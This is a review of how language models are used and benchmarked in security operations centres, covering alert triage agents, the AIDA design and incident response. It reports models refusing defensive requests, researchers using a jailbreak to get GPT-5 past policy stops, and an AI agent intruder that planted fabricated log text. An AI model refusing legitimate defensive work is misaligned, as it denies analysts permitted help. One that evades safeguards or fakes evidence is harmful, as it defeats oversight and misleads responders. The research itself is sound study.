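# AI models in security operations: alert triage, incident response and the refusal of defensive requests

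## How a security operations centre works and where AI models are used

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations run their own, and others buy the service from a firm that watches many customers at once. The work starts from logs, the records that computers, networks and online services keep of what happens on them. Much of the work is deciding which odd entries a person should investigate, and software has long done part of this sorting. Since about 2023, some analysts have also used large language models, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, first to explain what they found in the logs and more recently to search the logs as well. The companies that provide these models try to keep them from helping attackers, but this sometimes hinders defenders too, because both work with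 much the same material.

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), by the security training organisation SANS, found that 79% of security operations centres run around the clock and that a fully staffed one most often has between two and ten people. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the usual list of their tasks: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to confirmed threats.

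### One login, from log entry to recovery

Suppose an employee signs in to the company's email from Leeds at nine in the morning, and forty minutes later the same account signs in from Singapore. The login service writes a log entry each time, but nobody has looked at the entries yet. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a security vendor, collected investigations from working SOCs. Their paper, *CORTEX*, says such an entry holds the approximate location of the network address, the internet provider, the operating system, and a flag if the login is the first of its kind.

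The entry goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs and alerts from across the organisation and lets analysts search them. The system checks incoming entries against detection rules, which are written conditions. The relevant rule here is called "impossible travel". In Wei and colleagues' version, a pair of logins requires action if the two places are more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have made the trip in the time between. The logins from Leeds and Singapore meet both conditions, so the system raises an alert, a record that a rule has matched activity that may be an attack.

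Tier-1 analysts then triage the alert, making the first decision on whether to close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. For the Singapore login, they would check whether the employee is travelling, whether the company's private network sends traffic out through Singapore, whether the account has used that address before, and whether the device is known. If the private network explains the login, the analyst adds a brief note saying so and closes the alert.

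If nothing explains the alert, it moves up to the next tier of analysts. Job titles differ between SOCs, but *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical division of work from eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems. Its first-tier analysts sort alerts and do basic checks on malware and network traffic. Second-tier analysts do advanced log analysis and digital forensics, and senior analysts trace root causes and take malware apart to see how it works. For the login, analysts would investigate what the account did after nine-forty, such as whether it set up a rule to forward mail to an outside address. They would also check whether other accounts signed in from the same place and how the intruder got the password. They may have to search far back in the logs. *SherAgent* (2026) found that in a sample of 596 alerts, most attacks ended within four hours,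 while a few lasted more than a day and the longest about a month.

Containment stops the attack from spreading. Here the team ends the account's open sessions, resets the password and perhaps cuts the employee's laptop off from the network. During recovery, the team deletes the forwarding rule, rebuilds the laptop if it held malware, and returns the account to its owner. Someone also writes the report, which managers who never saw the logs use to make their decisions. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, reviewed thirteen public guidelines and found that such reports should cover, among other things, the root cause, the impact, the supporting evidence and how to prevent a repeat.

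In triage, a false negative is an alert about a real attack that the analyst closes as harmless, and a false positive is harmless activity that the analyst treats as an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues, whereas a needless escalation takes up a more senior analyst's time. Escalating every alert would avoid false negatives, but then there would be no triage, and senior analysts would have to review the whole queue.

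### Why alerts pile up

Rule writers aim for broad coverage because a narrow rule misses attackers who do things slightly differently, but a broad rule also fires on a great deal of ordinary activity. Tsegai and colleagues call such a match a benign trigger, meaning that the rule has correctly found the pattern it describes but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For their test data, they replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 433 recorded a successful login to a mail server, and all of these were harmless.

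An analyst often needs local knowledge to tell whether an alert is a real threat. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where one rule kept flagging connections to a tunnelling service, which can make a private machine reachable from outside. Such connections might be alarming in a bank, but university students run their own devices and set up these tunnels all the time. The analysts closed the alerts because they knew this, although none of the lookup tools contained that information.

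Better rules would help only up to a point, because attacks are so rare in the logs. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces this argument to the security researcher Stefan Axelsson. The share of alerts that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of log records that belong to an attack, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless records that it flags by mistake. If ten of a day's million records come from an attacker, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless records produces about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1% are real.

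The best measurement at hand comes from Yang and colleagues (2024), as reported in *The Exclusion Ratchet*. They counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day in one working SOC. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. Another 27% were failed attack attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

That is a single, busy SOC. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) found reported volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, and no standard benchmark. A vendor's survey, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), puts the median organisation at only about 100. These sources probably don't all count the same thing, since "alert" can mean every match of a rule or only what remains after software has merged and filtered the matches. Even 100 a day is a lot for a small team. One of the university analysts said a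 routine ticket (the case file for an alert) takes eight minutes by hand, and at that rate 100 of them take more than thirteen hours.

The team can also reduce the noise from a rule by adding an exception to it. Unlike closing an alert, which settles one case, an exception changes what the rule catches from then on, so an attacker whose activity fits the exception will raise no alert.

### Four uses of automation

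The oldest kind of automation is the fixed rule or script. The travel rule is an example. When it fires, a script might check the Singapore address against a list of known bad addresses, attach the result to the alert and, if programmed to, lock the account. The software only checks whether a condition holds. People made every other decision in advance, so if the company opens an office in Singapore, the rule will keep firing until somebody edits it.

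A trained classifier learns from old alerts and what analysts did about them, then gives each new alert a score or a label. Wei and colleagues mention AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past actions by closing alerts that look harmless and escalating the critical ones. A classifier can therefore set the order of the queue or, where the team allows it, decide what happens to an alert. People still supply the past cases, choose the score at which an alert may be closed, and investigate the alerts that remain. Classifiers perform worse when an attack resembles nothing in those past cases. Tsegai and colleagues add a second limit: developers fix in advance how the system processes evidence. If the login record is inconclusive, for example, a classifier cannot retrieve more evidence.

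An analyst can paste a command or part of a log into a language model and ask for an explanation. The analyst still makes every decision about the alert. The model has only the evidence pasted in, so the analyst must also choose that evidence and judge the answer.

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, choosing each search based on the last result. Banstola and colleagues built one called the Companion, and its lookups show why a fixed script is poorly suited to this work. Given an alert about a suspicious outside address, the agent checks reputation services to see whether the address is known to be malicious. It then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address. That search returns only a temporary network address, so the agent checks another record to find which device held it at the time, and then a register to find the device's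 owner. Finally, it drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action.

The tools an agent is given mostly determine what work is left to people. The Companion had read-only tools, so a bad run wasted an investigation but changed nothing on the university's systems, and an analyst closed every ticket. Other designs let the agent act. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of autonomy, from a model that gives one fixed response to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. They rate the risk as high from the fourth level, where a system pursues a goal with little oversight, and describe the fifth as hard to audit.

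### What analysts do with models in practice

The most detailed record of everyday use is Singh and colleagues' analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire sent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, between May 2023 and March 2024. In the largest share of queries, 31%, analysts asked what a command they had found in the logs did. Requests to write or improve text made up 22%, and questions about code, scripts and search patterns another 11%. Exchanges were short, and more than half of those that went beyond a single query stopped at two.

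Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. That may well be right, but the study's set-up also discouraged requests for verdicts. The model had no access to the internet or to the company's systems, and policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it had little basis for judging an alert. The participants were also volunteers at one company, a single analyst sent around 600 of the queries, and nobody measured whether the answers were correct or saved time.

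By comparison, the agent in Banstola and colleagues' study could look things up and did offer verdicts. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They reused some or all of its text on 98 of them (91%), kept its verdict on 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. Most of the disagreement came from the agent's caution. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. So even with a far more capable set-up, the analysts accepted the agent's investigative work more readily than its judgement. These figures measure acceptance and don't show who was right, since the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its draft before deciding.

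At the university, analysts hardly used the agent for the first four weeks, even though its lookup results were correct. The researchers then had it attach a screenshot of each source it consulted, so that analysts could check its claims quickly. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on nearly half of all tickets. The three heaviest users reported time savings of roughly 30 to 50%, based largely on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

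*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. Most valued AI models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), but a majority rejected them for detection and for analysing incidents.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 444 practitioners, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow. SANS sells training, so it is more independent than the tool vendors, though one vendor, Dataminr, describes itself as the survey's sponsor on its page for the *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026). The 79% is a loose figure because "AI or machine-learning tools" includes classifiers that long predate language models and an analyst's private use of a chatbot. The 36% is a better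 guide to how many SOCs have organised work around these tools. In Kohgadai's survey of 250 people, for a company that sells AI tools to SOCs, a similar share, 40%, said they run AI in their SOC.

### Why defenders handle attack material

Defenders handle attack material at nearly every stage of this work. An analyst may paste into a model a command that an intruder typed an hour earlier, and explaining the command means explaining how that step of the attack works. To learn what a suspicious file does, someone has to take it apart or run it on an isolated machine. To find out which accounts to reset after passwords are stolen, someone has to open the list of passwords and match it against the staff directory. Writing a detection rule for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) requires knowing what traces the exploit leaves, and the surest way to find out is to run it.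 Many teams also attack their own organisation to see whether the alerts fire. In Crowley's 2026 survey, roughly 94% of SOCs reported having staff or contractors for such exercises. The longer conversations in Singh and colleagues' data covered remote control of machines, changes to Windows settings and possible ransomware. An attacker could have sent many of the same questions in the same words, because a request to decode a script does not prove who is asking or why. One of the eSentire analysts stopped using the model immediately after it refused a request.

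## Alert triage: how agents decide and what they miss

A triage agent starts with one alert and a few search tools, and must either close the alert or escalate it. For example, a detection rule may raise an alert when a web server answers a request with a 400 error, meaning that it could not process the request. The cause may be a visitor who followed a broken link, or an attacker running a program that guesses the names of hidden pages. Most guesses are wrong, so these programs leave long runs of such errors.

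The agent first reads the alert record, which holds the rule number, the time, the machine, the address that sent the request and the page requested. It then writes a search, perhaps for everything else from the same address in the surrounding ten minutes. The SIEM runs the search and returns the matching records to the model, which picks the next step. The model would have good reason to escalate if the records showed two hundred failed requests in one minute, each for a different page, and to close the alert if they showed one failed request followed by ordinary browsing.

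An empty result is harder to interpret. The address may have done nothing else, or the agent may have searched the wrong ten minutes. The agent may also have searched for the name of the requested page, which would find nothing more if the attacker tried each name only once. It can try again, but it has a limited number of searches, and when they run out it has to decide on the alert.

### Five methods on the same 1,247 alerts

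Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark to measure how well agents carry out this loop. They replayed logs from a public dataset through their SIEM. The dataset labels the events that belonged to a staged attack, and 225 of the 1,247 sampled alerts match those events. An agent receives one alert at a time and never sees the labels. It can list other alerts by rule, machine or time, search for a user or an address, count alerts, look for unusual patterns and identify a machine. Every agent in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so differences between them come mainly from how each organises the work.

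The five methods are standard ways to get a model to reason with tools. The counts in the table follow from the rates Tsegai and colleagues published.

| Method | How the agent reaches a decision | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides in one pass | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
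| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |

Even the best method, Direct-Prompt, closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%. Direct-Prompt was also the cheapest, using about 5,000 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), against about 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. *Beyond Success Rate*, which tested newer models on different defensive tasks, also found that raising one model's budget brought little gain and that runs with many tool calls often scored lower.

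To compare the methods with a single number, Tsegai and colleagues use the F1 score. It combines precision (P), the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, with recall (R), the share of attacks that the agent escalates:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score reaches 1 only when the agent escalates every attack and nothing else, and low precision or low recall reduces it. Direct-Prompt scored 0.744, with near-perfect precision and poor recall. Chain-of-Verification scored 0.371.

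Evidence for most of the missed attacks was available. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five methods, and at least one method escalated each of the other 199. A SOC could run all five and escalate every alert that any of them flags, but it would then also escalate 143 harmless alerts.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the records of all 6,235 investigations, one for each method on each alert, to find what preceded the wrong decisions. Wrongly closing an attack alert was most clearly linked to empty searches. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. On harmless alerts, which should be closed, finding records changed the closing rate by less than three percentage points.

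The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, though it shows only that one search found nothing. Across the five methods, they closed an alert 1,148 times without retrieving any records. In 211 of those cases (18.4%), the alert was an attack. Attacks make up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

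Searching for longer did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. When they found records, ReAct and Direct-Prompt escalated attacks at nearly the same rate (69.7% and 72.4%), but ReAct found no records far more often. These are associations, and some attacks may leave so few traces that they lead to both empty searches and wrong decisions. None of the five methods checks whether the agent has searched enough before it closes an alert.

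Self-review made the agents' decisions less accurate. After investigating, Self-Refine reversed 95 of its decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification reversed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine's F1 score fell from 0.665 before the review to 0.550 after it, and Chain-of-Verification's fell from 0.669 to 0.371. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, and its false escalations rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned many escalations into closures, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, a general shift towards or away from caution can't explain both results. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only the same evidence and its own earlier reasoning to go on.

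Closing an alert usually ends its review, so a careful agent should search harder before closing than before escalating. None of the five methods did this consistently. The number of searches before closing and before escalating differed by at most 25%, and in four of the methods, agents ran fewer successful searches (those that returned records) before closing. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 successful searches before closing an alert and 2.55 before escalating one. Some of that gap is expected because an agent that finds signs of an attack is more likely to escalate, but none of the methods were designed to make an agent keep searching when it had found little.

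### AIDA, role by role

Tsegai and colleagues designed their own system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to address these failures. It divides triage among four components, three of which are the same language model with different instructions. They share a ledger that they can add to but not overwrite.

The Strategist runs the investigation. It reads the alert, requests up to five searches per round, and then commits to a written verdict, called a thesis, which cites entries in the ledger and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. It must commit once it has used all five searches.

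The Executor, ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the searches. It retries searches that fail and logs whether each one returned records, returned nothing or never completed, so that a failed search isn't mistaken for one that found nothing.

The Adversary then checks the thesis. It receives the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, because in the self-review methods the model could still see its earlier reasoning while checking itself. It can object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.

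The Judge reads the thesis, the objection and the evidence, then either decides or orders another round, up to a limit of three. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. The standard for closing one is stricter and requires either a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify stopping.

In one harmless alert from the test, for example, the SIEM had flagged a successful mail login from an internal address. The Strategist found seven successful logins to the same account from that address within three minutes and proposed escalation with a confidence of 0.95 because the timing looked scripted. The Adversary objected that the ledger showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed that there was no concrete evidence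 of an attack, found the login history complete enough, and closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, with the same model and tools, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, for an F1 score of 0.958. It made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, roughly as much as Chain-of-Verification.

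The published figures also show that the decision of AIDA's Judge differed from the Strategist's thesis on 31 alerts, all of them harmless alerts that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Adversary and the Judge therefore cut false escalations from 43 to 12, but they caught none of the attacks the Strategist had missed. The miss rate had already fallen from 40.4% to its final 3.1% by the time the Strategist committed to its thesis. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round.

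The Strategist's instructions may explain much of this. In them, Tsegai and colleagues warn that an alert's own content, such as the requested page or the name of the program that sent the request, is often the only evidence of a scan, and that a lack of related events does not make an alert harmless. This advice closely fits the attacks in the benchmark. The researchers wrote and adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. They tested AIDA with roles removed but not with this advice removed, so their tests don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the design.

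On the subset of 300 alerts used in those tests, the Strategist alone scored an F1 of 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Strategist also used less than a fifth of the tokens. Only the Judge had a clear effect. When the Adversary had the final say instead, the F1 fell to 0.895 and false escalations rose from one to nine.

The choice of model affected the score more than any role did. On the same subset, the full system scored 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, but 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. Tsegai and colleagues ran the five standard methods only on GPT-4.1, so the miss rates of 40% to 70% may not hold for newer models.

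### A filter that beats the agents

A more basic problem is that the benchmark's alerts can be sorted almost perfectly by detection rule. In the counts published by Tsegai and colleagues, two web-server rules, one for a 400 error and one for repeated 400 errors from the same source, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalates every alert from those two rules and closes the rest, without using a model or running searches, would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, for an F1 score of 0.989. AIDA caught two fewer attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones.

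Nobody could have written that filter without seeing the labels, which the agents never saw. In another organisation, the same rules might repeatedly fire on broken links. Tsegai and colleagues exclude trained classifiers on similar grounds, because a classifier needs labelled alerts from the SOC in question and their study is about agents that start without any. This is a fair reason to leave the filter out of the comparison, but it does not show that the benchmark is hard, and the paper does not compare the agents with a rule-number filter. A working SOC also has a record of its past decisions, so its analysts would probably notice such a clean split quickly.

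Results on a second recording suggest that AIDA can do more than recognise one kind of web error. This recording covers five days and includes more serious activity, such as cracking passwords and stealing data. In a sample of 337 alerts, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.927. But Tsegai and colleagues don't report how the attack alerts divide by rule or how the other five methods did on this sample. The one missed attack was an example of the page-name problem described earlier. The Strategist searched for a page that the attacker had tried only once, found only the original alert, and proposed closing it, and the Adversary and the Judge agreed.

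The attacks in the main sample also vary little. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 come from two kinds of scan, one that guesses page names and one that looks for weaknesses in WordPress, a common system for running websites. AIDA caught 217 of these and one of the other five, which recorded scans for other services and attempts to gain administrator rights. The 3.1% is therefore mostly a miss rate for web scans. Five cases are too few to give a rate for the other attacks, but an intruder gaining administrator rights is much more urgent than someone scanning a public website.

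Many SOCs might not want all of those scans escalated. Yang and colleagues, for instance, counted failed attempts separately from true attacks. By that standard, some of the closures that ALERT-BENCH counts as misses could be reasonable.

### The same error rates in a realistic queue

Attacks make up 18% of the ALERT-BENCH sample, far more than most SOCs would see if they left out failed attempts. The base-rate formula from the previous section shows what AIDA's error rates would mean in a more realistic queue. Here it applies to alerts instead of log records, where d is the share of attacks that the agent escalates and f is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates.

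In the benchmark, AIDA escalated 218 of 225 attacks (d = 96.9%) and 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts (f = 1.17%). If 10 in 10,000 alerts were attacks (b = 0.001), AIDA would escalate 9.7 of the 10 attacks and about 117 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. Of the 127 alerts reaching the senior analysts, about one in 13 (8%) would be real, compared with 95% in the benchmark sample.

With AIDA, the analysts would read 127 alerts instead of 10,000 and see nearly all the attacks, though only one in 13 of those alerts would be real. Direct-Prompt wrongly escalated only one harmless alert in the benchmark. In the same queue it would escalate about 16 alerts, of which six would be real. Its F1 score would be about 0.46 and AIDA's about 0.14, so the ranking would reverse. AIDA would catch nearly four more attacks, with roughly 29 extra false escalations for each. Many SOCs would accept that, since a missed intrusion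 can do far more harm than a few wasted hours. The estimate for Direct-Prompt is shaky, however, because it rests on a single error.

AIDA's false-escalation rate may not carry over to another SOC. Three rules, covering mail logins, general network warnings and the start of encrypted connections, produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the sample. An agent that handles those three kinds well gets a low rate even if it wrongly escalates rare harmless activity, such as a script that an administrator runs once a year. The rate in the second recording was about 0.6%, based on only two errors.

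The result also depends heavily on b. At the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured, about one in 120 AIDA escalations would be real. The share of useful escalations is much higher if a SOC also wants to see failed attempts. An F1 score from a sample rich in attacks does not show the effect of this choice.

### What other benchmarks measure

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the evidence along with the alert, whereas ALERT-BENCH makes the agent find it. In the triage part of the paper's benchmark, SIABench, each of 135 alerts comes with a recording of the surrounding network traffic, which the agent examines with security tools. GPT-5 was right on 98% of the alerts from one traffic dataset and 97.1% from another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% and 88.6%. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, scored 75% and 51.4%, mostly because it treated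 harmless alerts as attacks.

Overall, GPT-5 missed three of 55 attacks, or about 5%, far fewer than the standard methods missed in ALERT-BENCH. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and also had the right evidence, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference mattered more. GPT-5 also made no mistakes on the 80 harmless alerts, but that is a small sample. An agent that wrongly escalates 3.7% of harmless alerts would still get all 80 right about one time in twenty, and it would send about 370 of every 10,000 harmless alerts to analysts.

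SIABench also includes 25 full incidents with 229 questions, adapted from training exercises for junior analysts. The questions cover, for example, which address scanned the network and whether the attacker stole any passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with about 82% of the questions right in an average incident, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25. GPT-5's average was slightly lower, and it got every question right in five incidents. One reason agents missed questions is that some answers depend on others. For example, an agent that can't extract a malicious document from the traffic can't answer anything about what the document does. The researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, for GPT-5 because it had stopped on policy-violation errors in some scenarios.

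*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) requires agents to search for evidence themselves. Wu, Velazco and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. An agent gets a starting alert and a question, such as which account an attacker used, and must answer it by querying 57 tables of logs whose structure it doesn't know in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains a step on the way to the right one, with 0.4 for the last step before the answer and less for earlier ones. Over 589 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582 and GPT-4o averaged 0.293. Scores roughly doubled between GPT-4o and the newest models tested, which date from late 2025, so current models probably do better.

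Every question in this benchmark assumes that there was an attack and that the logs contain the answer, so an agent never has to decide that nothing is wrong, which is most of the work in triage. But two of the experiments bear on why triage agents fail. In one, Wu and colleagues removed the alerts from the database and left only raw logs, and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alerts, it rose to 0.459. Some of that rise is because the researchers built the questions from the alerts. Even so, agents seem to rely heavily on existing alerts, which they won't have if an attack triggers no detector.

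In the other experiment, Wu and colleagues let agents try a question up to three times, retrying only if the previous answer scored too low. GPT-4o's score with ReAct rose from 0.354 to 0.563. Having the model criticise its failed attempt before retrying did not raise the score further. The gain came from knowing that the answer was wrong, and a triage agent in a live SOC has no such signal. The result is consistent with the failure of self-review in ALERT-BENCH.

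*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests reading rather than searching. Models answer multiple-choice questions about reports of what a malicious file did when it ran on an isolated machine, and about published reports on attackers and their methods. A question can have several correct options. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the main score counts an answer only if the model picks all the correct options and no others, while a second score gives partial credit for overlap. If the correct options are A and C and the model picks only A, it gets 0 on the main score and one half on the second.

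Meta and the security company CrowdStrike developed the benchmark. When it launched, Cybersecurity News reported that models had an accuracy of about 15% to 28% on 609 malware questions and 43% to 53% on 588 questions about attackers. The scoring is strict, so these figures look worse than ordinary exam marks would. They are results for 2025 models and offer little evidence about triage, because the model doesn't look for evidence or decide what to do with an alert in this test.

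Wei and colleagues came closest to real conditions by testing the CORTEX system on investigations from working SOCs. In CORTEX, one agent matches the alert to a type of investigation, others gather evidence for each type, and a last one writes the report. The system escalates the alert if any investigation finds grounds to do so. CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it took about two and a half minutes per alert, more than three times as long as the single agent.

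Wei and colleagues report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. They say they calculated this rate on alerts the system had labelled as needing no action, which is not what the term normally means, so the figure is hard to compare with AIDA's 1.2%. If it has the usual meaning, CORTEX would escalate about 1,400 harmless alerts in the queue of 10,000 described above. The results also omit recall, so readers can't tell how many real attacks the system closed. The test treats the decisions analysts made at the time as correct, so an agent that repeated an analyst's mistake would get credit for it.

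### Counting errors in a live SOC

These benchmarks test agents working without an analyst. The university field study tested agents and analysts together, but it measured acceptance rather than accuracy. Wei and colleagues say that AACT and similar classifiers cut workloads and miss few attacks, but they give no figures. For language-model agents, the strongest evidence on missed attacks still comes from replayed logs.

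Misses are hard to count in live work because nobody rechecks most closed alerts. A SOC could recheck a random sample, but attacks are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. In the queue with 10 attacks per 10,000 alerts, an agent with AIDA's miss rate would leave about one attack among every 32,000 alerts it closed. Even with Direct-Prompt, reviewers would have to recheck about 2,500 closed alerts to expect to find one. It would take less work to use the attack exercises that most SOCs already run and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes, though this would measure misses only for the kinds of attack that the team thinks to stage.

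## Incident response: investigation, containment and who may act

Response begins once the team has good reason to believe an attack is real. A triage agent only sorts alerts, but a response agent may recommend or take steps that shut down a working service, so its mistakes can themselves cause damage. The work has six tasks: rebuilding the timeline, extracting indicators of compromise, finding which credentials the intruder touched, containing the attack, restoring systems and reporting. Models already do some of these. After an intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responders used a model to map the timeline, extract indicators, confirm which credentials the attacker had touched and work out the impact, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*.

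### The six tasks and how to check them

After an intruder breaks into an online shop's payment server, a model can rebuild the timeline by reading logs from the server, the network and the login service, converting their times to one time zone and listing the intruder's steps in order. If the model must cite a log record for every entry, a short script can confirm that the record exists and has the stated time. This catches invented entries, but not missing ones or misreadings of real records. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* gave a model a device's documentation before its log file, which should make misreadings less likely. Dating the break-in too late is especially harmful because the team may then restore a backup that already contains the intruder's changes.

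Indicators of compromise are traces the team can search for on other machines, such as a network address, a domain name or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). They are the easiest output to check, since each is an exact string that has to appear in the evidence. It's harder to check that the string points only to this attack. An address at a large cloud provider may serve both the intruder and thousands of ordinary websites, and blocking it cuts off those websites too. If the model misses an indicator, another infected machine may go unnoticed.

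A model can list every password, key and access token stored on the server and search the login records for later use of each. The team can compare the list with its own register of keys. One missed key lets the intruder back in, which is worse than the some disruption a needless reset causes, so teams often reset everything the intruder could have reached. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked in that incident. A team that resets everything still needs the model's list to decide which keys to replace first.

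Containment requires choosing which machine to cut off, and choosing the wrong one causes an outage and leaves the attack running. A model can propose a machine, and a person or a script can check its name against the machine inventory and look up which services depend on it. After the machine is cut off, network records show whether the suspicious traffic has stopped.

To restore the server, the team can either remove what the intruder left behind or wipe the machine and rebuild it from a known-good image, a stored copy of the system from before the attack. Removal works only if the team has a complete list of the intruder's changes. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, recommends rebuilding rather than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly invented. In the Hugging Face case, the attacker was an AI agent that left made-up log text behind, so even an accurate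 reading of the evidence could lead to a false account. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for SANS that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell harmless leftover code from real rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence). A team that rebuilds still needs a timeline so it can choose an image that predates the break-in and close the hole the intruder used.

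Models save the most tedious work when they draft reports. One practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that analysts spend significant time filling in report templates and writing summaries. But the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kramer and colleagues (2025) in which models without tools and structured reasoning struggled with incident summaries and needed human help to get them right. A reviewer can trace each claim in a draft to its evidence. If nobody does, the organisation may fix the wrong cause, or give customers and regulators a false account that it later has to correct in public.

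### Investigating ten compromised machines

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on most of these tasks together. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. The researchers set up ten cloud machines, attacked each over a network and took a snapshot of its disk. An agent received the snapshot, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to write reports on the intrusion and the machine's weaknesses, and a plan for repairing the machine. Only 30–40% of the attack actions could trigger alerts. The rest left only traces on the disk, such as an altered configuration file.

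Security experts broke the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. For each one, a report could earn three detection points, for finding the problem, giving sufficient evidence and identifying the root cause. The repair plan could earn two more, for a correct step and for completeness. The three models that did the scoring were also among the 23 tested, which is a weakness because a model may give higher scores to reports written in its own style.

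Claude Opus 4.7 came first, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but no model fully solved any of the ten cases. All 23 models did worse at planning than at detection, and GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection but only 36.0% for planning. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower planning scores mostly to incomplete repairs rather than wrong ones. An agent would propose killing the malicious process and deleting the file, but not replacing the stolen credentials or checking that the service still worked.

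The agents were weakest at finding persistence mechanisms, the changes an intruder makes to keep access after a restart or a clean-up. On average they earned 75.4% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and connections, but 58.8% for persistence. Conventional scanning did much worse, scoring 43.6% and 2.1% respectively. Agents are therefore worth adding to an investigation, but a team that cleaned a machine using only an agent's list would often leave the intruder a way back in, which is another reason to rebuild the machine instead.

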